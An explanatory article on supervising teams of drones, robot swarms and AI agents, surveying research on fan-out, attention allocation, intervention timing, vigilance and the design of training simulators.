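# Training people in simulators to supervise teams of autonomous machines and AI agents

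## What does it mean to supervise a team of autonomous machines?

In supervisory control, a machine's software does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Airliners on autopilot and largely automatic power stations work this way. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of military drones by Cummings and Mitchell, defines supervisory control as monitoring a complex system and now and then exerting some control over it through an automated agent.

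Supervising one machine is intermittent work, so a supervisor has attention to spare for a second machine, then a third. Managers have good reasons to want this, including lower staffing and training costs (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*). The first drone fleets had several people to each aircraft, and drone makers, delivery companies and armies have since been trying to get one person to supervise several aircraft. People who use AI agents (software systems built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools) now often have several running at once.

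### Steering, supervising and commanding

Cummings and Mitchell draw the tasks of operating a drone as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The next loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop is the mission, which for a surveillance drone means deciding where to point the camera and interpreting what it shows. If an inner loop fails, every loop outside it fails too.

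Someone who steers a drone by hand must constantly control its flight and has little attention left for the mission, let alone for another aircraft. One person can take on several drones only once software flies them all and does much of the navigating. Each drone still has its own task and problems, so the supervisor deals with them one at a time, perhaps giving one a new route before turning to another that has lost its radio link.

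In a swarm, by contrast, the machines coordinate with each other through local rules, and the supervisor commands them as a group. The supervisor might order the swarm to search a district without specifying which drone takes which street. One person can then supervise many more machines. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes work at Oregon State University in which one person supervised about a hundred robots of different types in a city. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands are necessary at large scale but make it harder for the supervisor to see what any one machine is doing and to redirect it. Some swarms also do better if the supervisor waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence.

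The same distinctions apply to software. A programmer who types every command is steering. One who gives separate tasks to four coding agents and checks on each in turn is supervising independent machines. One who gives a single goal to a lead agent, which divides the work among other agents, is closer to commanding a swarm, although the agents are usually coordinated through a hierarchy rather than local rules. In that case, the programmer sees a combined result and may know little about which agent made which choice.

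### The supervisor's cycle

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervisory work into five roles that repeat in a cycle. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, summarises them as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

A supervisor with four search drones, for example, plans before takeoff which areas to search, in what order, and what to do if the wind picks up. Teaching, or instructing, the drones means turning that plan into something the software can execute, such as waypoints, altitudes and no-fly zones. The supervisor then monitors the flights to see whether they go as intended, and intervenes if a drone drifts off its route or a new target appears. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from the flights, so if the drones kept losing their link behind a certain ridge, the next plan routes them around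 it.

The supervisor of an AI agent plans by deciding which task to hand over and which files or accounts the agent may access, and instructs by writing the task and its limits. The supervisor monitors by reading logs, test results and proposed changes, and intervenes by stopping the agent, correcting it or finishing the job by hand. The supervisor mostly learns which kinds of task the agent gets wrong.

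Chen and colleagues note that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were, so a careless brief leads to more supervision later. The supervisor's work also depends on how much authority the software has, which engineers grade on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts only once the person approves, as when a coding agent asks permission before running a command. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

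Four terms recur in the research on this work.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A supervisor who sees that a drone's battery is at 30% but doesn't realise that the drone can no longer get home has only the first of these. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, described a way to test situation awareness by showing people recordings of multi-vehicle flights, interrupting them with a memory task, and questioning them about the flights at random moments.

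*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. In one fault-diagnosis experiment that Chen and colleagues review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid.

*Calibrated reliance* means relying on a machine where it is dependable and checking it where it is not. Relying too little is also a failure, because a supervisor who checks everything gains little over operating the machine directly.

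*Transfer of training* is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another, especially the effect of simulator practice on performance in real operations.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

The standard measure is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before the team's performance stops improving. The usual formula comes from work at Brigham Young University. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich started with a very simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits.

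When left alone, such a robot performs well for a while and then badly. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it stays above a chosen minimum acceptable level of performance without human attention, and a robot with a long neglect time has a high neglect tolerance. Its interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard.

One full cycle for one robot therefore lasts NT + IT, and the person is busy for IT of it. The share of the person's attention that each robot takes up is

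$$\frac{IT}{NT + IT}$$

If every robot takes the same share, the number of robots that fit into one person's whole attention is that fraction turned upside down:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The "plus one" is the robot the person is attending to while the others run on their own. For a car with a human driver, the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is close to one.

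Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. The fan-out, or the number of drones one supervisor can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If each drone also waits 5 seconds for the supervisor, the fan-out falls to 60/(15 + 5) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the denominator because a waiting drone is already performing below standard.

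A longer neglect time doesn't always make a robot more useful, though the formula can be misread that way. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can gain neglect time just by moving more slowly, which makes it arrive later. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the orders could use up all the time gained. Neglect time is also hard to measure, because a robot that is quickly closing in on its target may look effective until it hits a dead end and has to turn back. The problem is worse with AI agents, since an agent that misread its task in the first minute can go on producing tidy work for hours.

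The larger problem is that demands do not arrive in turn. In the example, each cycle lasts 75 seconds, and five drones at 15 seconds each fill all 75. The supervisor can handle five only if they come due one after another at even intervals. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a queue forms when several drones need help at once. If two do, the second waits 15 seconds. If a squall hits all five together, the last waits a full minute, and the supervisor has no spare time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, the example supports three drones (60% busy), since a fourth would take the supervisor to 80%.

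In the 2008 experiment, drones spent more time waiting for supervisors to notice problems than waiting in queues. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions, after 90 to 120 minutes of training. They used one of four versions of a planning aid, ranging from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired by itself unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the supervisor had not noticed that anything was wrong. Putting the measured waits into the formula cut the estimated fan-out by 36% for the most automated version of the aid and by up to 67% for the others.

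Those percentages are rough because each version had only three people. The ranking of the causes is more believable. In one version, the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Lapses came about when supervisors became absorbed in fixing the predicted bottlenecks and lost track of what the drones were doing.

Perkins goes further and argues that neglect time conflates how long a machine can be left alone with how long a particular person chooses to leave it. A nervous supervisor gets much less out of the same drone. Across three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted measured fan-out better than the older formulas, which overestimated it.

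How many machines one person can supervise also depends on what supervising involves. Porat and colleagues ran a series of simulator studies with highly experienced military drone crews. With suitable aids, one person could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft, but the limit was three when the job was to run the missions and the cameras. Beyond three, a team usually did better than one person, and the researchers shifted from asking how many drones one person can handle to how several people should divide them.

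### What NASA's simulations found

NASA is interested in how many aircraft one pilot can supervise because cargo drones and pilotless air taxis will have to share the sky with ordinary traffic. At its Ames centre in California, Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, had fifteen active-duty drone pilots control one, three or five aircraft in a simulation of the busy airspace around Oakland. Each pilot flew all three set-ups, spending 40 minutes on each. They had to send aircraft to circle over targets, complete checklists, talk to air traffic control and avoid six scripted conflicts with other traffic.

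The pilots could keep a safe distance from other aircraft even when they controlled five aircraft at once. They made their first avoiding manoeuvre after about 12 seconds with one aircraft and about 15 with three or five. They put safety ahead of the mission, and mission efficiency dropped sharply with each increase in the number of aircraft. The pilots took about 15 seconds to respond to a conflict involving an aircraft they were not currently viewing, and about 30 if they had to deal with another conflict first.

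A second group, at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, worked with the Florida Institute of Technology and presented its results in January 2026. According to Aerospace America, the researchers first flew five real drones at once, each watched by a different person. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several drones, and showed participants static mock-ups of a screen with ten. The participants said that monitoring ten would leave them much less attention for each drone. The researchers concluded that going from four drones to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

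A consultant in the audience took this to mean that more than four aircraft per person is a problem, and others have since repeated the number as a NASA finding. It's a weak basis for a limit because, in the magazine's account, the evidence against ten aircraft was people's comments on still pictures, with no measured performance. Michael Politowicz, one of the Langley researchers, was more careful and said the answer depends on what the person has to do, which varies greatly between small drones and air taxis.

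Later in 2026, NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no cockpit, simulated flights between two Bay Area airfields with one supervisor for three aircraft. NASA supplied the air traffic controllers, and the scenarios included more than one emergency at a time. The researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. Brinkmann reported for Aerospace America that Wisk had announced one person could safely manage all three aircraft, but neither account gives the measurements.

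Results for small delivery drones look very different. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the record of a meeting at Langley on how a few people might run many aircraft, includes results from pilots at the delivery company Wing. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues varied the number of "nests", the ground sites that the drones fly from, between 10 and 24, and the pilots' workload and situation awareness hardly changed. Adams concluded that the amount of communication a job requires matters more than the number of aircraft. However, when two crewed aircraft came near at the same time, the pilots' overall workload was at its lowest and their situation awareness fell, so a supervisor who isn't busy may still be missing something.

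The results for three air taxis and two dozen drone sites are compatible because an air taxi in controlled airspace involves constant talk with controllers, while a delivery drone on a fixed routine seldom needs anyone. In the formula, the drone has a long neglect time and a short interaction time.

### Why training matters

So far the remedy for overload has been better automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this creates a problem of its own. Bainbridge described chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated whatever they could and left people the rest, which was essentially watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

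Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant controller brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice. People have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an average day.

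Knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need to know the current state of the process. Controllers who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators can't be relied on to watch the process continuously either. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

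Bainbridge's paper is short and relies mostly on reasoning, with few experiments, and its argument is weaker for fleets in one respect. Bainbridge grants that frequent alarms give people plenty of practice, and a supervisor of twenty drones has to deal with faults in all of them. The supervisor therefore stays practised at common interventions but gets little practice with rare failures. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual workers, which the next generation would not have. A fleet supervisor who has never flown a drone by hand is in the same position as that next generation. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* extends the worry to people who check the output of language models.

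Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let people control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This is hard to arrange with a fleet, because whoever flies one drone by hand neglects the others. Her alternative was practice on a simulator, but she warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

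## What skills does a supervisor need?

Bainbridge advised investing in training but didn't specify what to teach. Research on robot teams suggests that supervisors need six skills, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Skill | What it involves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing attention | Choosing which machine to deal with next, and how many to use at all | Simulator experiments |
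| Noticing and diagnosing faults | Seeing that a machine has a problem and working out the cause | Experiments on noticing and repair; mostly expert analysis on diagnosis |
| Deciding when to step in | Telling a machine that will recover by itself from one that won't | One small experiment comparing novices with experienced people |
| Predicting the team | Knowing where the machines will be and what a command will do to them | Experiments with simulated swarms |
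| Timing commands | Giving an order when the team is ready for it | A mathematical proof, and experiments with simulated swarms |
| Staying alert | Keeping watch for hours when almost nothing happens | Long simulator sessions |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several drones and found no field studies that resembled the missions companies and emergency services have in mind. University researchers wrote it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as the final report of project A26.

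### Dividing attention

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight robots in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The robots had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from an unmapped building and get out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. The supervisor dealt with one robot at a time, giving it a destination, correcting its route or helping it pick up an object. To help with a pickup, the supervisor had to find a particular city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for searching camera images.

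Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight, even though a supervisor with eight could have left two outside. Only three people did something like this. Most of the others sent in more robots than they could handle, then spent the last minute ordering them out empty-handed, too late for some. All of them had already completed three full practice sessions.

If people are bad at choosing which robot to attend to next, perhaps software should choose for them. The researchers used the recorded sessions to model the mission, covering how a robot's state changes with and without attention, how long the person takes to choose the next robot, and which robot the person chooses. They then varied only the choice of robot to search for the best order of priorities in each minute. The resulting schedule, for example, gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes.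 The model predicted that people with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed the schedule.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In the manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In the guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in the automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the software chose. The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic mode, although the differences between modes were small enough to be due to chance.

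One reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot in the automatic mode than in the manual mode, while the model had assumed that the handling time would stay the same. People who pick a robot themselves usually have some idea why it needs attention, but when they are sent to one they have to work that out on arrival. The researchers had also upgraded the computer between the two experiments. Its more sensitive mouse wheel cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15, which made the model's predictions inaccurate until the researchers corrected for it.

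Crandall and colleagues concluded that a computed schedule should guide supervisors but leave the decision to them. Eight of the twelve participants liked the guided mode best, and several said it had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic mode least, though it lowered reported workload. The experiment provides stronger evidence against dictating the schedule than for offering guidance, since the guided mode produced no clear gain in scores over the manual one. The case for guidance rests mainly on participants' preferences and on how badly most of the first group had managed eight robots.

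### Noticing and diagnosing faults

A supervisor has to notice when a machine needs attention. In the bombing simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, drones lost far more time to unnoticed problems than to waiting their turn for the supervisor. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes two experiments on ways to help supervisors with this. People had to use a team of robots to find disaster victims while keeping the robots in working order.

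In the first experiment every fault took the same effort to repair, so the order of repair should have made no difference. People worked with no help, with a queue that sent them to one failed robot at a time, or with a panel that listed every failed robot. Both aids led to faster repairs, but the panel worked better than the queue. As in the rescue mission, the likely explanation is that people deal more efficiently with a robot they have chosen.

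The second experiment used faults that took different amounts of time to repair. A stuck robot or a frozen camera was quick to fix. A robot that responded to commands two or three seconds late took longer, and one whose position no longer updated on the map took longest. In theory, a queue that puts the shortest repairs first should get the most robots working again. People with this queue repaired robots better than people with a first-come, first-served queue, but people with the plain panel did about as well, even though they didn't follow the shortest-first rule. People with either queue missed fewer victims than people with the panel and found the work less demanding. The shortest-first queue was therefore the only aid that helped people do well at both repairing robots and finding victims, although it helped less than the theory predicted.

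These experiments measured how quickly people repaired faults, which combines noticing, diagnosing and fixing. The evidence on diagnosis alone comes mostly from expert analysis. The ASSURE researchers interviewed specialists and broke the supervisor's job into steps for two missions, package delivery and lighting controlled fires along a ridge. They then listed how each step could go wrong and identified 78 possible causes of decision errors, 18 of which involved automation. Four of those 18 were hardware or software failures, and the other 14 concerned how far the supervisor trusted or understood the automation.

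Broken equipment needs repair, while a supervisor who misreads working equipment needs training or a clearer display. The researchers also suggested that, once supervisors have the basic knowledge for the job, further memorising may help less than practice at recognising and judging critical situations. This proposal is reasonable, but the researchers based it on a count of the ways to fail, without estimating how likely each one was.

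### Deciding when to step in

A supervisor who has noticed a problem still has to decide whether to intervene, since many robots can free themselves. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this decision at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their 27 participants were staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI or robotics, eleven had moderate experience but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

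The participants watched a tracked robot explore tunnels in a simulator. It used the same autonomy software and control screen that CSIRO's team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for underground robots. Each person saw four missions in which the robot ran into trouble at a planned point, such as a narrow tunnel or a slope. They could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements up to that point were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

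Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. One person in the middle group had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes recovered in that time.

The experienced participants also placed better waypoints, which directed the robot away from the trouble. In the first mission, many of the others sent it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger. Overall, the robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate participants than alone. Help from novices did not improve its performance, and some of their interventions made things worse. In the third mission, where the robot had no serious trouble until near the end, it did best without human help.

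Novices didn't seem to know how little their help was worth. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and the middle group only 4.2. An instructor would therefore learn very little by asking trainees whether they felt ready.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that five experienced people is a small group. The statistics also appear to treat each person's four missions as independent results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Because the study compared people who already differed in experience, it can't show that practice made anyone more patient. Perhaps the biggest limitation is that each person watched only one robot. Someone supervising a team can attend to other robots while one recovers, but has to remember to check on it. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to signal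 when it needed help, and that preference would probably be stronger with ten robots to watch.

### Predicting the swarm and timing commands

In some robot swarms, a supervisor can get better results by waiting before giving a new command, even when they know what to order, because the robots need time to settle after each command. This effect is called neglect benevolence. Thome (2014) demonstrated it in the poster *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, using small wheeled robots that were forming a square when the supervisor wanted a line.

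1. The robots set off for their places in the square. Each moves quickly while it is far from its place and slows down as it gets near.
2. The supervisor learns that the mission now calls for a line. If the order goes out at once, every robot heads for its place in the line from wherever it happens to be.
3. If the supervisor waits, the robots continue towards the square. For some of them the place in the line is on the way, so they are getting closer to it at a good speed.
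4. At some point the swarm has come as near to the line as its present course will take it. After that, waiting only costs time.

Suppose one robot's place in the square is 10 metres ahead, and its place in the line is 8 metres ahead in the same direction. Its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its remaining distance, and it counts as having arrived once it is within 10 centimetres. If the supervisor orders the line immediately, the robot slows down as it nears the 8-metre mark and takes 44 seconds to arrive. If the supervisor waits 16 seconds, the robot moves faster because it is still heading for the 10-metre mark, and it is at the 8-metre mark when the order comes. If the supervisor waits 46 seconds, the robot has gone too far and must come back, which takes 75 seconds in total, including the wait.

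In general, if the supervisor waits for a time $s$, the total time is

$$T(s) = s + R(x(s))$$

where $x(s)$ is the swarm's position at that moment and $R$ is the time it needs to get from there to the new formation. Waiting pays for as long as each extra second of it takes more than a second off $R$. In a real swarm some robots will have to turn back, and neighbours react to each other's positions, so the best moment is a compromise across the whole group.

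Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that waiting before giving an order can improve the result in a class of systems whose motion follows linear equations, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. In one formation change that Sycara presents, the best time to give the order was 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another example, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the order was delayed. A swarm can meet some deadlines only if the supervisor waits before giving the order.

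A person can't do the calculation in their head. It requires working out how long the swarm would take to settle if the order were given at each of many different times, according to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field. As a shortcut, the survey suggests estimating from the time since the last command and from how well aligned and tightly grouped the robots are. A person could plausibly learn to see these things.

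An earlier experiment shows how impatient people can disrupt the robots they supervise. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) gave 21 people ten minutes of training, then had them steer 40 simulated robots around a field to find hidden targets. When a person ordered a new direction, each robot misread it slightly, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' until their headings matched. If the person gave another order before then, the errors returned.

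People gave about 28 direction commands per mission when the robots responded at once. When the researchers added a 10-second delay each way, people gave about 18, because they waited to see each command's effect. The swarm held together better with the delay, but people found fewer targets, 16.7 on average against 19.9, because they were steering with out-of-date information. A display that predicted where each robot would be by the time a command could take effect raised the average to 18.9, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with no delay. Because waiting improved the swarm's cohesion but not the mission's results, the experiment is indirect evidence for neglect benevolence. It is better evidence for the value of prediction, since the display made predictions that people couldn't easily make themselves.

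Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested how well people time their commands to a robot swarm. While the swarm was moving towards one formation, each person had to choose when to divert it to another. The researchers compared these choices with the optimal moment, calculated by computer. People learned to approximate the optimal timing, and they did better with a display that showed the "consensus variables", the values that the robots adjust to match their neighbours'.

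Sycara, one of the researchers, explains that the display was needed because people recognise a flock by how its members move together, and robots changing from, say, a circle to an S provide few such cues. An observer therefore can't easily tell how close the swarm is to either shape. The 2014 paper had argued that people are poor judges of the best moment and need software to calculate it. The later result is more encouraging for training, because it suggests that people can learn to judge the moment themselves if the screen shows them the right information. But it concerns only one kind of change in a simulated swarm, and a supervisor who has learned to judge the timing for one swarm may have to start again with another that follows different rules.

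### Staying alert when little happens

A supervisor may have no decisions to make for much of the time. A Predator drone pilot described 90% of the job as "sheer boredom", with up to 12 hours spent watching a single house. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, gives two explanations for why attention fades in such work. The first is that the dull displays used in laboratory experiments leave people bored and without a sense of control. The second is that automation itself causes the problem by turning active controllers into monitors, in which case better displays won't be enough.

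At MIT, researchers ran a long simulation in which people supervised several vehicles with very little to do. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, reports that participants on average gave the task their full attention only 34% of the time and ignored it for about 44%. Those with low vigilance performed worse. The best performer was distracted for 10% of the session. The second best was distracted for 45% of it but did about as well by regularly switching attention back to the screen. MIT News reported the experiment as a sign that some distraction may help to keep people alert, but a few high scorers are weak evidence for this, because they may have been skilled enough to do well despite being distracted.

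Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to get other people to adopt the second-best performer's habit. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, with six targets to find in each session. In one session they heard chimes through headphones to prompt them to look back at the screen. The rate of the chimes rose and fell over time. The students were free to read, eat, talk and use their laptops.

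The chimes made no significant difference, and scores were slightly lower with them. These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so there was little to correct, and some wondered why the system was prompting them when they were already working. They earned $400 each, with a $250 gift card for the best score, which may have helped keep their attention on the task. The task required only 2.1% of their time, but they were busy for 14.6% of it, partly because they gave the vehicles extra instructions.

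The most distracted student appeared to follow the chimes, and scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, so this is weak evidence that they help. The students also paid less attention in their second session than in their first, which may be a more useful result. Several explained that they now knew how little watching the system needed. A supervisor who has worked a hundred shifts has had much longer to learn this, so an experiment of one or two sessions could easily underestimate how inattentive supervisors become.

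### How much is aptitude, and how much can people learn?

The best evidence of learning comes from the formation task, where people's timing improved with practice. General knowledge of robots may also help a good deal. In the tunnel experiment, the middle group knew some robotics but had never used the simulator, and their interventions were nearly as useful as those of the experienced group. Choosing how many robots to use looks harder to learn, since most people still used all of them after three practice sessions, though nobody had tried to teach them to leave any behind.

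In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, Lin (2017) studied differences between people supervising several simulated drones. Their tasks included analysing images and authorising weapon releases, and some participants had a heavier load of additional tasks than others. People with more video game experience performed better and felt less distress. Men and women also differed in stress and performance, but these differences were no longer significant once Lin took gaming experience into account. This is a reason for recruiters to ask about relevant experience and ignore gender.

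Lin suggests that skills from gaming may carry over to drones. But people who are quick and calm under pressure may also enjoy games more, in which case training other people on video games wouldn't help them. We can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right, and the same doubt would apply to programming skill as a predictor of success with AI agents. Conscientious people were more engaged and performed better when the workload was high. A tendency to boredom seems to predict performance less well. The best and worst performers in the MIT chimes experiment had the same score on a test of it, although with nine people only a very strong link would have shown up.

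ASSURE's A26 project was meant to establish which aptitudes a supervisor of several drones needs. The researchers reviewed existing measures and highlighted workload, situation awareness and attention, but couldn't say which of these are critical, alone or in combination. Workload isn't really an aptitude, since it depends on the job as much as on the person. The researchers also found no specific measure of aptitude for multitasking, a notable gap for this kind of work.

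The project originally planned a simulation with human participants, but in 2021 it dropped this and expanded the computer modelling instead. For package delivery without unexpected events, the researchers ran 8,875 simulated trials with up to 100 drones. The number of drones, and how many took off at once, often had the largest effects on the supervisor's estimated workload. Such a model can help plan shifts and experiments, but it can't show which real people would be good at the job because it simulates the supervisor from assumptions. The earlier experiments offer little help with selecting supervisors, because only a few of the papers ASSURE reviewed had measured participants' spatial ability, working memory or control of attention.

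## How does a training simulator for a team of machines work?

A training simulator puts a real person in the supervisor's seat and simulates everything else, including the vehicles, their cameras, the radio link and the weather, whereas ASSURE's computer model simulated the supervisor as well as the drones. Simulation suits this kind of training because many supervisors see their machines only on a screen. Humann, Pollard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Physical Robot Swarm Testbed at ARL*, a US Army report, that a simulated swarm can look identical to a real one on the display, as long as the person in command isn't physically with the machines.

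### The parts of a simulator

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) has developed a swarm of small drones called Valkyrie and a simulator for it. *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units* (Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the simulator that handles up to 40 drones and combines three programs. The first is the control station, which supervisors also use to command the real drones. The second, MASIM, moves the simulated drones according to the supervisor's orders. The third, VBS4, is a military training game that adds soldiers, civilians and vehicles to the landscape and draws the view from whichever drone's camera the supervisor selects.

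Suppose the supervisor outlines a valley on the map and orders the drones to search it. A typical simulator then runs through these steps, over and over, many times a second:

1. The order crosses a simulated radio link, which may delay it or lose it.
2. The autonomy software divides the valley among the drones and decides where each should fly next.
3. The vehicle model works out how each drone actually moves, given its top speed, the wind and its battery.
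4. The sensor model works out what each camera would pick up from there, mistakes included.
5. Positions, battery levels and detections travel back over the link to the supervisor's screen.
6. The recorder stores all of this with the time.

SCRIMMAGE, a simulator from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), builds each vehicle from separate modules for sensing, communication, autonomy, control and motion. A designer can simulate a worse radio by replacing only the communication module.

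How far a supervisor can trust the map depends on the communications link. If the link has a two-second delay, a drone flying at 12 metres per second is 24 metres ahead of its icon. If the link drops for 40 seconds, the drone could be anywhere within 480 metres of its last known position. The simulator therefore has to track where the drones are separately from where the screen shows them. It has to record both so that the instructor can show the trainee afterwards what was really happening.

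A sensor model has to reproduce the real sensor's mistakes. In early versions of the Norwegian simulator, drones detected every target within range of their cameras, even under trees. A supervisor trained on those versions could easily have learned that an area without detections is empty, which is a dangerous belief in a forest. The researchers later accounted for vegetation and added false targets to represent warm spots in the terrain that the drones mistake for people.

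The simulator should use the real control screen if there is one. Otherwise, designers borrow from existing interfaces. For example, *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (2017) describes a search-and-rescue simulator laid out like the strategy game StarCraft II, with a large map in the middle, a small map of the whole city in one corner and the drones' camera views on the right. For a large swarm, a heat map may work better than separate icons. *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming* found evidence for this in a study with 100 participants.

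The scenario script sets out where everything starts, what it does and what goes wrong. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) splits the script into two files. One describes the mission, including the area to search, the zones to avoid and the probability that the target is in each part of the area. The other sets the starting positions, routes, weather and camera noise. The simulator trains search algorithms, but the division would also suit human trainees, who could be briefed from the mission file while only the instructor sees the other. The software produced more than 9,000 variations of search missions in one suburban neighbourhood, and that many would stop trainees from memorising the answers.

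Fault injection is the deliberate failure of a simulated machine, sensor or link to see whether the trainee notices and responds. Faults can be part of the script, or the instructor can trigger them during the run. *Integration of First Person View drones in simulation* (Hafeneder, 2024) proposes a version for exercises with real drones. An instructor's station would add noise to a drone's satellite position, degrade its video as it approached a virtual jammer, or cut the pilot's control. The instructor would always see the drone's state and could cancel any fault at once. This is a safety measure with real drones, but in a virtual exercise it would also let the instructor remove a fault that has overwhelmed a beginner.

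The simulator usually records commands, alerts, positions and voices. SHaSTA, a swarm simulator for research, can also record eye movements and brain activity and match them in time with events in the simulation. Some systems mix simulated machines with real ones. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes a military experiment in which 30 virtual drones flew in formation with physical ones, and the supervisor couldn't tell them apart on the display.

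### HutSim and the virtual-reality simulator

HutSim, the Human Teaming Simulator, is software for people working with a team of drones that divide tasks among themselves. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues extended it into HARIS, which runs in a web browser (*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, 2023). Its scenario editor lets a user place drones, targets and hazards on a Google map of anywhere in the world. Hunt and colleagues estimate that someone could build a simulation of a real disaster site in five minutes. Each scenario is a plain text file that also sets the drones' algorithm and the screen options, so an experimenter can change any of these without restarting the system.

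The standard mission has five drones and 12 unknown targets, some of which are casualties. An algorithm assigns drones to targets to minimize energy use. As a drone approaches a target, a blurred picture appears on the screen and gradually sharpens. The supervisor can wait for a clear view, or classify the target early as "casualty" or "no casualty" so that the drone doesn't have to fly the rest of the way. The supervisor can also reassign drones by hand.

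This gives the person practice in judging when the evidence is good enough to act on, which is a real supervisory decision. But Hunt and colleagues built HARIS for experiments, and their demonstration includes no results from people. They ran the mission without human help as a benchmark, which they expected people to beat.

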